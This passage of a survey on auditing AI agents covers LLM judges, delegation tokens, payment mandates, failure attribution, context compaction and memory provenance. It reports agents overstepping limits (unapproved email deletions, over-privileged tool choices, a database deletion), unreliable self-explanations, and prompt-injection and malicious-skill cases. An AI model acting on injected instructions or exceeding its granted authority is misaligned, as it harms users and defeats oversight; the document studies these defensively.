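"Disclose nothing that identifies the customer" is not a structural policy, because no single field in the log shows whether an email broke it, even if the log holds the full text. A program can search for names and account numbers, but it would miss "the man who returned the blue van on Friday with a broken mirror", and somebody who works at the rental office may know who that is. Whether the text identifies the customer depends partly on what the recipient already knew, which is probably not in any log. Even a perfect reader therefore could not decide some rules of this kind. One of Nian and colleagues' open problems is to determine which of the others a machine could decide.

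The most direct approach is to give a language model the record and ask whether the agent complied, but recent tests of this are discouraging. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent could change airline bookings or retail orders. In 11 of the 120 conversations that people labelled, the agent made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. A small model acting as judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy document.

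A much stronger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered entirely correct. A simple program that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55. The program had an advantage because the benchmark specified whether each task called for a change. It also missed 25 cases in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time.

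On the broader question of whether the agent complied with the policy, none of the judges or programs Im tested did better than answering "compliant" every time, which would have matched about 69% of the human labels.

Judges can also report violations that did not happen. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for policy violations by a simulated flight-booking assistant. Fixed checks covered 16 of the 20 rules, and a model helped judge the other four, such as whether the assistant had obtained explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labelled 208 of these judgements by hand and disagreed on one. The judge agreed with them on 39.6% of the rest, reporting 121 violations they did not find and missing four they did. The researchers found violations in about 20% of the cases, so always answering "no violation" would have been right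 about 80% of the time. All the violations the judge reported for the confirmation rule were false.

The errors also distorted the training, because the auditing model was rewarded for violations the judge reported. Under one training method, reported breaches of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, and a fixed check confirmed none of them. Mishra and colleagues then rescored all the results with fixed checks, though they acknowledge that these may miss some violations that depend on meaning.

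Using several strong models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a committee of three models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) agreed with human annotators on 24 of 30 runs from one benchmark, but it found only one of the five violations the annotators had found. A committee that never reported a violation would have agreed with them on 25 runs.

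### Letting a model extract and a rule decide

A second approach limits the model to narrower questions. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which applies this approach to documents, turns each part of an organisation's policy into a logical formula made up of simple statements. For each new document, a model determines which statements are true of the text, and the formula determines whether the document complies.

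For the customer rule, the statements might include "the email contains a full name" and "the email describes a particular transaction". A formula could prohibit a name on its own, or a date of birth combined with a postcode. If the verdict is wrong, an auditor can find out whether the model misread the email or somebody wrote a bad formula. The company also applies the same definition of "identifies" to every email.

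The model can still misread the text. If it answered six such questions about each email and got each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all six right for only about 89% of emails (0.98^6). The formula also covers only the kinds of disclosure its author thought of, so an email that mentions the man with the blue van might still pass.

*NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into fixed checks on an agent's tool calls before the agent runs. This suits a rule such as "send money only to known counterparties", which is written in ordinary language but can be checked by a program from recorded fields. A mistake in the translation would affect every call, but a person can look for it beforehand.

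*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) tested a system that extracts rules from a lender's policy and has a model check applications against them. The extracted rules varied very little between runs. The system found problems that manual reviewers had missed, but it also raised some false alarms. The study covered only a few applications and concluded that the tool could support manual review but not replace it.

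### Is a model's verdict the same kind of evidence?

Another auditor can rerun a fixed check and see which field decided the result. If the verdict is wrong, the auditor can look for the error in the record, the rule or the program. A model's verdict is harder to test this way, and getting the same verdict twice is poor evidence that it is right. Im's small judge gave the same answer 98.2% of the time when run twice, and Mishra and colleagues' judge did so more than 90% of the time, but both were often wrong.

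A model's verdict can also depend on wording that should not matter. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that republished copyrighted health information. A DeepSeek model acting as the judge rated the run safe all three times under the original policy. When the researchers moved an exception to the front without changing the policy's meaning, the judge rated the same run unsafe.

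Missing information can also lead a check to reject a legitimate change. In Im's experiment, a model checked some changes before the agent made them, but the software gave it only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status began at character 950. The model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because the text it received did not confirm the status. The correct verdict on that text was "undecidable", but the check had no such option and treated a missing field as a failed condition.

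These weaknesses matter a great deal under Zhao's decision rule. One exception contradicts a claim, so a judge could overturn a true claim with a single false accusation. A claim is supported only if every action conforms, so a judge that misses violations can't establish support either. A model's verdict should be treated more like an expert witness's opinion, with its weight depending on how often that model, with that prompt, has been right about the same rule. An auditor can reasonably use the verdicts to choose which emails a person should read first, as long as somebody also reads a sample of the emails the model passed.

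Human judgments aren't always a reliable standard either. Im and a colleague, annotating the same conversations, agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of them, and in 74% after meeting to clarify the criterion. Mishra and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly, probably because they were judging one specific rule at a time rather than a whole policy document. Im recommends breaking policies down in the same way, separating clauses that a program can check against particular events from those that need interpretation.

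## Who authorised the action?

Suppose an employee asks a company's support agent, agent A, to answer a customer. Agent A delegates the task to agent B, which writes the email and sends it with a mail tool. The responsibility chain for that email runs from the mail tool to agent B, then to agent A, then to the employee. A log often records only the mail tool and agent B.

Logs usually identify the agent that made a request but not who delegated the task to it, because of where the recording software sits. Suppose agent A hands a task to agent B, which then sends a request to a gateway. The gateway receives B's request and credentials, but not the earlier hand-over from A, which is often a few sentences in B's prompt and may have happened on another company's servers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the Auditability Card for Aegis.

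Responsibility sometimes branches rather than following a single line. For example, agent B might have combined a customer summary from agent C with a discount policy that agent D looked up, and the mistake might lie in the combination. For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph, in which an arrow from one component to another means that the first's output influenced the second's action.

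### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Let *R* again be the set of relevant actions in a run. For each action *s*, let *D*(*s*) be the number of links in the true chain, and let *d*(*s*) be the number an auditor can recover, counting back from the executor and stopping at the first gap. If *F* is the set of actions for which *d*(*s*) = *D*(*s*), attribution completeness is

AC = n(*F*) / n(*R*)

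and attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered:

ACD = (1 / n(*R*)) × Σ *d*(*s*), summed over every action *s* in *R*

Suppose the agents take ten relevant actions, each with the same four links as the email. The record contains all four links for three actions, and only the tool and agent B for the other seven. Then

AC = 3/10 = 0.3

ACD = (3 × 4 + 7 × 2) / 10 = 2.6

An average depth of 2.6 links means little without the true length of the chains, because it is nearly complete for chains of three links but poor for chains of eight.

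Stopping the count at the first gap can also hide useful information. If the seven incomplete entries also named the employee and lacked only agent A, the depth would still be 2.6, because the count stops where agent A should be. But a customer who wants someone held responsible for the email may care much more about the employee than about agent A.

### Acting as the user or for the user

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to, for example, read your calendar. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that permission passes once, from one app to one service. An agent may act long after anyone last spoke to it and may call several services in a row. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged therefore tend either to let the agent reuse the employee's own token or to give it a broad, long-lived API key.

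If the agent reuses the employee's token, the mail service's records show that the employee sent the email. If it uses a token with broad access, the records may show only which company sent it. Railway received a broad token of this kind with the request to delete PocketOS's database. The token identified an account but not the agent or its task.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) uses the term "impersonation" for an agent's reuse of a user's identity, and recommends explicit delegation instead. A delegated token contains two identities, usually the user in a field called "sub" (for subject) and the agent in a field called "act" (for actor). A mail service that receives the token can then record that an agent made the request and on whose behalf.

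### How a delegation token works

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, propose building such tokens on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the related standard for signing in to one service with an account from another. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a separate proposal, adds rules for longer chains. Applied together to the email, they would work roughly as follows:

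1. The employee signs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for who its users are, and registers agent A there.
2. The employee issues a signed delegation token that names the employee and agent A, lists what A may do and gives an expiry time. In this case A may read one customer's record and email that customer until 11:00.
3. When A hands over the writing, agent B receives a token that allows less. B may email the customer until 10:30 but may not read the record. The new token keeps the employee and agent A in the chain.
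4. B presents its token to the mail service, which checks the signatures and identities, confirms that no step added a permission, and compares the request with what the token allows.

The third step limits the damage if agent B misbehaves, because agent A can pass on only permissions it already has and can withhold some of them.

Somebody still has to turn the employee's wishes into precise permissions. South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the permissions and the user approve them. If a user writes that the agent may edit the folders for project Alpha but not the financial ones, the model lists the permitted folders and the user corrects the list. South and colleagues prefer limits on resources, such as folders or accounts, to limits on tasks, because ordinary software can enforce resource limits even if an attacker tricks the agent. They accept that the model may translate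 a request wrongly and that users may approve the permissions without checking them properly.

Agents in different organisations may also describe the same permission differently. In another of their examples, a project agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with its own precise reading of the request, such as read-only access to two columns of a transactions table. The user or the project agent approves this reading, and the log records it. An auditor can then see how both sides understood the permission.

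### Checking the hand-overs afterwards

A mail service that checks a token at 10:05 may keep no record of how agent B came to hold it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose four kinds of record to fill this gap:

- interaction records, for what users asked and approved
- action records, for what took effect at a tool or service
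- delegation records, for who gave which authority to whom
- authorization transition records, for changes in what an agent may do, such as an approval or a withdrawal

The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, so it has less standing than the working group's draft on agent identity.

The draft includes sample records that share a trace identifier, which is the label an auditor would use to group the records of one run:

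| Time | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Action | Agent-42 creates a calendar event for user-123, with permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | Delegation | Agent-42 gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30 |
| 10:02 | Authorization transition | User-123 extends a permission to read the calendar so that it also covers writing |

Kühlewind and Birkholz present these as separate illustrations and probably did not mean them to describe a single run. If they did, an auditor would have two things to investigate. The agent apparently wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved it, and it passed on a permission to send email that no record shows it had. A program could find both problems without reading the email or judging what the model was trying to do.

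### Which agent was it?

A chain of authorisation is useful only if an auditor can find out who or what each name in it refers to. South and colleagues distinguish local identifiers, which have meaning only inside one organisation, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can look up. "Agent-42" in a company's log is a local identifier. To trace an email from agent-42, a recipient outside the company needs a global identifier and a provider that knows which person or organisation registered it.

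An identifier also needs protection against misuse. An attacker could alter one in transit, invent one that appears to come from a well-known company, or copy a genuine one and attach it to a different agent. A signature covering both the identifier and the agent's output guards against all three, but South and colleagues note that any later change to the output, even a harmless one, breaks the signature. If a company's mail server added a standard footer to an agent's email, the recipient could no longer verify who sent it.

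Protecting users' privacy can make it harder to trace who authorised an action. OpenID Connect can give an agent a different pseudonym at each service, so that a shop and a bank cannot combine their records to follow the agent's user. An auditor with records from both could not match them either, and would need the identity provider to say which pseudonyms belong to the same agent.

### What a valid token leaves unproved

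If nobody has stolen the signing keys, a valid token is good evidence of which user gave which agent which permission, and for how long. It does not show that the agent used the permission for the purpose the user intended. Nian and colleagues make a similar criticism of the scheme by South and colleagues, arguing that it covers the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

A valid token doesn't identify the message that led to the action. An agent might use the same token to send an email because its user asked, because a stranger in a shared chat asked, or because a web page contained an instruction.

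Kodathala's gateway tries to close this gap by tying each tool call to a message. The user's software signs every message with a secret key. In each tool call, the agent has to include the identifier of the latest message the gateway has verified. If a stranger poses as the owner, their message has no valid signature, so it cannot give the agent the owner's permissions.

Kodathala compared this design with two others on nine incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead autonomous agents. The gateway blocked all nine. Rules about each call's arguments, without verified identities, blocked four. Delegation tokens without such rules blocked none.

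The comparison supports combining identity with detailed limits, but it is weaker evidence about delegation tokens in general. Kodathala built the winning system and decided which incidents were in scope. A token that restricted the recipient and the amount might have blocked some of the nine incidents.

Kodathala acknowledges that tying calls to messages also has a limit. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of a document, and the document contains an instruction to forward the document to an outside address. The agent's call to the mail tool would carry the identifier of the owner's genuine message, so only a rule about recipients could block the call. The log would show which message came before the email, but not what inside the run caused the agent to send it.

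### A payment, step by step

Card payments were designed for people who press "buy" themselves. When an agent pays, the merchant needs evidence that a person authorised the purchase, and that person needs evidence of exactly what they authorised. Two recent schemes provide this evidence through signed mandates, which are permissions that software can check.

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, describes a proxy that stands between an agent and its tools and compares each call with a mandate. Suppose an office manager wants an agent to buy a printer. The mandate might contain:

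| Field | In the printer example |
|---|---|
| Principal | The office manager, identified by a signing certificate |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, identified by its key and model version |
| First grant | Pay one of three named shops up to $100 without asking |
| Second grant | Pay one of the same shops up to $300 if the manager confirms |
| Quota | $300 in total |
| Validity | Until Friday at 18:00 |
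| Delegation | Not allowed |
| Signature | The manager's, covering all the other fields |

The agent finds a printer for $240. Only the second grant covers that amount, so the proxy holds the payment and shows the manager the request and the relevant part of the mandate. The proxy would refuse a request for $320, because neither grant covers it. It makes these decisions without using a language model.

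This protects the manager's side, but the shop also needs something it can verify. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes three mandates at launch, an intent mandate for the request, a cart mandate for the final basket and a payment mandate. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates. A Checkout Mandate secures what the user is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate secures the payment. Each has a matching receipt.

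According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, both mandates have an open and a closed form. The names suggest that an open mandate leaves some details for the agent to fill in, while a closed one is tied to a particular purchase.

In the printer example, the shop would check the signature on the Checkout Mandate and compare the items and price with the basket it offered. The payment network would check that the Payment Mandate covers this amount and this shop, and that it belongs to this checkout. This is a simplified account, and the specification describes each party's duties in more detail.

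AP2 intends the mandates to serve as evidence in disputes. How much they help depends on the complaint:

| The manager's complaint | What the signed documents can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "I never approved this" | The manager's key signed the mandate | Whether somebody else was using the key |
| "I approved $240 and you took $420" | The amount in the mandate, for comparison with the bank statement | Who caused the difference |
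| "I asked for a laser printer" | The model of printer in the checkout | What the manager told the agent, and why it chose that model |
| "The box was empty" | What the shop agreed to sell | What arrived |

The mandates are most useful for the second complaint, because it concerns a field that somebody signed. For the third, the manager needs the agent's log, and the shop has no reason to keep a copy. Whether the manager gets the money back is a separate question.

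Neither scheme has much evidence behind it yet. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi's paper contains a plan for testing it but no measurements. More than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported AP2's launch, but their support does not show how many payments use it. UCP, a commerce protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, uses them only when both the shop and the buyer's platform have declared support, so some purchases will have no mandate.

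Racioppi also leaves open how spending limits should work when agents delegate. Each sub-mandate must stay within the mandate above it, so it cannot add permissions, last longer or weaken human oversight. If the manager had allowed delegation, the agent could have given two sub-agents a limit of $300 each. Both sub-mandates would satisfy the rule, but together the sub-agents could spend $600 unless the proxy counted every payment against the original $300. The same problem arises with Sterling's two agents that share a budget.

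### Following the chain across different frameworks

Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example in which a user asks their agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket they cannot cancel. Any of the three agents might be at fault. Each company has its own software and log format, and none has much reason to adopt another's.

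Nian and colleagues list following the chain without a shared event format as an open problem. The most promising approach is probably for each request to carry a small set of labels, while each company keeps the rest of its log in whatever form it likes. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that web requests carry identifiers for the whole task and the previous step, along with the current actor, the party it acts for and the chain so far. An auditor could use these to link the airline's log to the agency's, even if the two logs had nothing else in common.

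Even a few labels need an agreed meaning, which they do not yet have. The draft's text puts the user in the "sub" field of a token, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* does, but the draft's sample token puts the agent there. An auditor who applied the wrong convention to a token would name the wrong party. The draft lists a common format for delegation chains as future work.

The labels also have to be passed on at every step. If the agency's agent copies the user's request into a new message without them, the airline's records begin with the agency and omit the user. An agent could also attach false labels. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore distinguish a lightweight chain for tracing from a cryptographic one inside the token, which is much harder to forge. They leave the question of how an auditor should reconcile the two to later work. They also acknowledge that their architecture cannot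 help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

A full chain can reveal more than the companies want to share. The airline would learn which agents took part earlier and roughly how large the task was. The draft suggests replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves an organisation. The airline could then pass on its record without knowing who the user was, but an auditor would need the agency's help to trace the ticket back to the user.

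### What a skill should carry with it

When an agent loads a skill during a run, the skill adds a link to the chain of authorisation that people may not have planned for. Nian and colleagues suggest that a skill might need to carry at least a signature, a version, the scope of its permissions and an Auditability Card.

Kodathala cites the package postmark-mcp, which lets agents send email and had 15 clean releases before a later one added code that secretly passed emails on. A log entry with only the package's name would not show whether the agent had used a clean release. The version number would, provided that nobody could replace a release without changing its number. A hash of the files would show it even if someone had replaced a release under the same number. A signature would identify who published the harmful release but would not have stopped it if the usual publisher had signed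 it.

Auditors may also need the record after the agent has stopped using the skill. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw and found a skill containing an instruction to edit MEMORY.md, a file that shapes the agent's behaviour in later sessions. If the edited file led the agent to send a bad email a month later, the log of that run might not include the skill at all. The memory file would need its own history that lists the skill and version responsible for each change.

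Permission scope is the hardest of the candidates to rely on, because a skill usually describes its limits in ordinary language for the model to follow. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models followed such limits, using 60 skills for email, online shopping and file management. It arranged the skills and tools in five levels of privilege, from read-only access to bulk or administrative control, but did not show the models these levels. Many requests could be met with either a narrow skill or a broader one that was easier to use.

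In the first task, the models chose a skill from a list of short descriptions. They picked one with more privilege than necessary, or gave no usable answer, in 36% to 53% of cases. In the second, they received the right skill with its full documentation, including its limits, and chose the tools to carry it out. They failed in 45% to 67% of cases, and for most models nearly all the failures came from choosing tools beyond the minimum set. When a broader tool was more convenient, every model failed at least 75% of the time.

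These rates probably overstate how often agents would exceed their authority in practice. Li and colleagues designed the requests to make broad options tempting and never told the models to use the least privilege necessary. In the second task, they counted any tool outside the minimum set as excessive, even one that could only read data.

Li and Zhao cite a figure of under 15% for requests handled with the least authority throughout. They get it by multiplying the rates of exactly right answers in the two tasks, which assumes that the errors are independent. For the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, that gives 0.548 × 0.261 ≈ 14%. But the remaining 86% is not all overreach, because it includes answers that used too few tools. On the same assumption, Opus 4.7 would have exceeded its authority or failed to answer in 1 − (0.645 × 0.526) ≈ 66% of requests.

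Even the lower figure is a good reason not to assume that an agent stayed within a skill's written limits. A useful record would list the permissions the skill declares, the permissions the harness granted and the tools the agent used. It would also show whether a person or the model selected the skill, because if the model chose an unnecessarily powerful one, the people involved may not know.

### Authority is not the same as liability

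An auditor who recovers the whole chain of permissions can say who authorised whom. Liability for the damage is a legal question, and the liable party may not be the one who authorised the action.

South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, which can make a principal responsible for acts that a third party reasonably believed the agent had permission to perform. The doctrine developed for human agents, and it is uncertain how far courts will apply it to software. If they do, a company whose purchasing agent spent $900 against a $300 limit might still owe the shop the money, because the shop had no way of knowing about the limit. If the shop could read a mandate stating the limit, it could hardly claim to have believed that the agent had permission to exceed it.

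Companies can also be liable when nobody formally delegated anything. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable, without needing a token or chain of records, for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but the tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure.

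Existing law on electronic contracts also covers some errors. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and one did not follow it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of a mistake the procedure would have caught. South and colleagues argue that checking a delegation token could count as such a procedure. A shop that skipped the check might have a weaker claim to the manager's money.

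Racioppi goes further and models the mandate on the contract of the same name in Italian civil law, so that signing one would legally delegate authority. The principal could also approve a refused action afterwards, which would change the action's legal position but leave the refusal in the log. Racioppi accepts that this reading is not settled law. For now, a signed mandate is better understood as evidence a court may consider than as a document that determines liability.

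## What caused the agent to act as it did?

A complete responsibility chain shows who allowed an agent to send an email, but not why the agent sent it. Nian and colleagues treat these as separate problems and describe the second as largely open.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to draft renewal letters and adds, "Do not email clients." The agent emails a letter to a client anyway, with a mail tool it had permission to use. It may have followed an instruction hidden in a web page, or relied on an out-of-date memory from an earlier run. The harness may have dropped the employee's instruction when it summarised a long conversation. Or the model may have had the instruction in its prompt and disregarded it. The mail tool's log would look the same in all four cases, but the company would need to fix something different in each.

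### The agent's explanation as evidence

When an auditor asks an agent why it acted, the model generates a new answer from whatever is in its prompt at that moment. It has no stored record of its reasons to look up.

If the harness had dropped the instruction from the prompt, the employee might ask the agent, "Why did you email a client when I told you not to?" The question puts the instruction back into the prompt, so the agent may well apologise for ignoring it. That apology would be a false admission, because the instruction was not in the prompt when the agent sent the email. The PocketOS agent's later account of the deletion is unreliable for the same reason.

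Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning deserves more weight than a later explanation because the model generated the tool call partly from it. It can still leave out something that influenced the model, or give a reason that made no difference. Shah and Kathrotia assume a model may misreport both what it read and why it acted, so they have the harness write every audit record. Stated reasoning is still useful as a lead. If the agent wrote "the client asked for the letter by email", an auditor can check whether the prompt contained such a request.

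### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers call finding the agent and step responsible for a failure "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, which contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer questions that required, for example, browsing the web or reading files.

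The benchmark defines the responsible step by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z(*τ*) be 1 if the run *τ* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the mistaken action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, adjust the later steps to match, and call the result *τ*′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(*τ*) = 1 and Z(*τ*′) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and applying this definition. Each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations.

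The best of the first automated methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has since tested eight methods on the same 184 failures, each with the same three recent models. The table gives the range across the models for four of the methods.

| Method | Exact step | Within three steps | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
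| All at once (2025): a model reads the whole log and names the step | 15–18% | 61–73% | 62–63% |
| Binary search (2025): a model repeatedly chooses which half of the log contains the error | 32–38% | 61–65% | 55–64% |
| AgentRx (2026): software derives rules for the run, and a model judges the violations | 36–40% | 65–68% | 50–60% |
| DeFA (2026): a model maps which steps used which earlier information | 49–53% | 69–72% | 69–72% |

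In one of DeFA's examples, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and left out a film that was in the table, and at step 19 the system gave the wrong count. DeFA linked the three steps, compared the table with how the second agent had used it, and correctly attributed the wrong count to step 16.

The rows of the table are comparable with one another, but part of the rise from 14.2% to about 50% comes from newer models rather than better methods. Binary search, one of the original three methods, now reaches 32% to 38% with them. Better models don't help every method, however. Reading the whole log at once still finds the exact step less than a fifth of the time, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent gain from larger models when it simply prompted them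 for the answer. Deng and colleagues were testing their own method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

AgentRx is at some disadvantage in this comparison because it looks for a different step from the one annotated in Who&When. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) defines the critical failure as the first one from which the agents do not recover. In one Who&When run, the agents recovered from the annotated error by switching from a web browser to a file reader, then made a later mistake about a file and did not recover. AgentRx should pick the later step, which would be scored as wrong on Who&When. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work in locating the step, but that figure can't be compared with DeFA's scores.

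DeFA scores much higher, 76% to 80%, on a sample of 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators made each of its 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if it failed. This gives a more reliable answer key than expert judgement but seems to make the task easier, since reading the whole log at once finds the exact step in 68% to 72% of these runs.

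For an auditor, the main weakness is poor accuracy on long runs. In Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time with the one model for which Deng and colleagues report this figure. A shortlist may be more useful than a single answer. With the same model, the steps DeFA considered included the correct one in 83.2% of all runs, but it chose that step in only 52.7%.

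These benchmarks also concern failed tasks, not unauthorised actions. If the agent drafted excellent letters and then emailed one without permission, Z would be 0 and the run would have no decisive error. An auditor could redefine Z as 1 whenever a forbidden email goes out, but these scores don't show how well the methods would then work. If the log omits the point where the harness summarised the conversation, no method can select that point.

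### What a summary drops

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a run approaches that limit, the harness usually replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. These summaries tend to keep the goal and the next steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied how compaction affects side constraints, which are instructions about how to carry out the task, such as "do not email clients".

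The first test used an agent that could list, read and delete emails. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added, "don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary produced by compaction had left out the user's instruction to wait.

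The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions and dropped it in the other 75. The agent made unapproved deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%). The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five different continuation messages, so they provide somewhat weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would.

Shah and Kathrotia cite the larger study's finding that compaction keeps only 17% of user constraints on average. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and checked whether each survived. Results varied widely. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none of the constraints, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. The researchers built many of the histories by joining separate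 conversations, which may have made an early constraint look irrelevant to what followed. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest that rewriting the conversation, rather than shortening it, causes the loss of constraints. They cite a study in which replacing old tool outputs with placeholders worked as well on coding tasks as summarising them. Wang and colleagues' results don't fully support this, because keeping only the last five turns still loses constraints even though it rewrites nothing. Whether constraints survive probably depends on whether the user's own message stays in the prompt.

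Their remedy applies that principle by having a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness adds after each summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the inserted constraints. In a test with two possible answers, it also raised the share of responses that complied from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

### What memory keeps without its source

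Persistent memory can also lose the source of a claim. Suppose a supplier's document says that a client prefers to receive contracts by email. If the harness stores this as "the client prefers email", the agent can't determine in a later run whether the claim came from the employee, the client or a stranger. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse, because the memory keeps the claim but loses the limits on how the agent may use it.

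The researchers wrote 350 pairs of histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact or instruction directly. In the other, it came only from a source that could not authorise its use. They then tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from popular memory systems, with seven models. The limits on what a source could authorise disappeared in 48 of the 49 combinations of instructions and model.

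That number includes every combination that failed even once in 350 cases, but on average the limit disappeared in 17.8% of cases. The 49th combination succeeded only because it stored none of the claims. The systems stored the unauthorised claim in just 26% of cases, and not storing it was the usual reason that nothing went wrong. When they did store it, they lost the limit about two-thirds of the time (17.8 / 26.0 ≈ 68%).

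Agents given a memory without its source later took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. They took the same action in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it, so they were not distinguishing between the two. Describing the source in the memory's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that stated what the memory could authorise reduced them to 5.8%.

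Shah and Kathrotia report that in one complete system, such labels, assigned automatically, reduced unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 to none, without reducing the number of authorised tasks completed. But even with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases in the controlled test.

A memory from a good source can also be out of date. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which agents that only added memories did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing contradicted entries kept the agents accurate.

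### A record at each transfer

Injected instructions, lost constraints and memories without sources all arise when the harness moves information from one place to another, for instance from a web page into the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia call these movements state transfers and propose that the harness record each one. They identify eight kinds, six of which are relevant here. The other two are delegation to another agent and rollback to an earlier state.

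| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool's output enters the prompt | The output contains an attacker's instruction | The source, a trust label, a hash of the text and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly: the harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | A rule has no control behind it, or an unsuitable memory returns | Hashes of everything loaded, and why it admitted each memory |
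| Compaction | The summary drops a constraint or an identifier | The constraints and identifiers kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The harness stores an unverified claim | The source passages, the writer and what the memory may authorise |
| Consolidation: the harness merges memories | The merged entry loses its source or keeps a stale fact | The entries it came from and any that it replaces |
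| Action | The agent does something unauthorised | The tool, arguments, approval and time, and the passages in the prompt |

The identifiers in the hash-chained records matter most for finding causes. Every passage that enters the prompt has an identifier, and every summary or memory lists the passages it came from, so an auditor can start from the email and work backwards.

The harness has to assign the trust label. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line claiming a trustworthy source defeated a simple check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Matching each output to the tool call that produced it prevented this.

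Labels can also become too cautious. If the harness summarises 50 trusted messages and one web page together, and gives the summary the lowest trust level among them, it marks the employee's own instructions as untrusted. Summarising trusted and untrusted text separately avoids the problem.

Ordinary software can make most of the checks, such as whether an account number in the conversation also appears in the summary. Constraints are harder to check because a summary may rephrase them. For example, it takes a language model to judge whether "Letters are for internal review only" preserves "do not email clients". The harness should therefore store the model's prompt and answer too, so that an auditor can review its judgement.

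### From "do not email clients" to a sent email

Suppose the harness in the renewal example keeps these records. The employee gives the instruction at 9:00. At 9:40 the agent opens a long price list, which fills the prompt and triggers compaction. The summary reads, "Preparing renewal letters for 40 clients; 25 drafted. Next: finish the letters and get them to clients." At 10:15 the agent sends the first letter.

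| Evidence | What an auditor finds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mail tool's log | The agent sent a letter to a client at 10:15 | Why |
| Authorisation records | The employee's grant allowed the agent to use the mail tool | Whether the employee had ruled out this use |
| Full transcript | The employee wrote "do not email clients" at 9:00 | Whether the model could still read this at 10:15 |
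| Compaction record | The harness dropped the constraint at 9:40 | Whether something restored it later |
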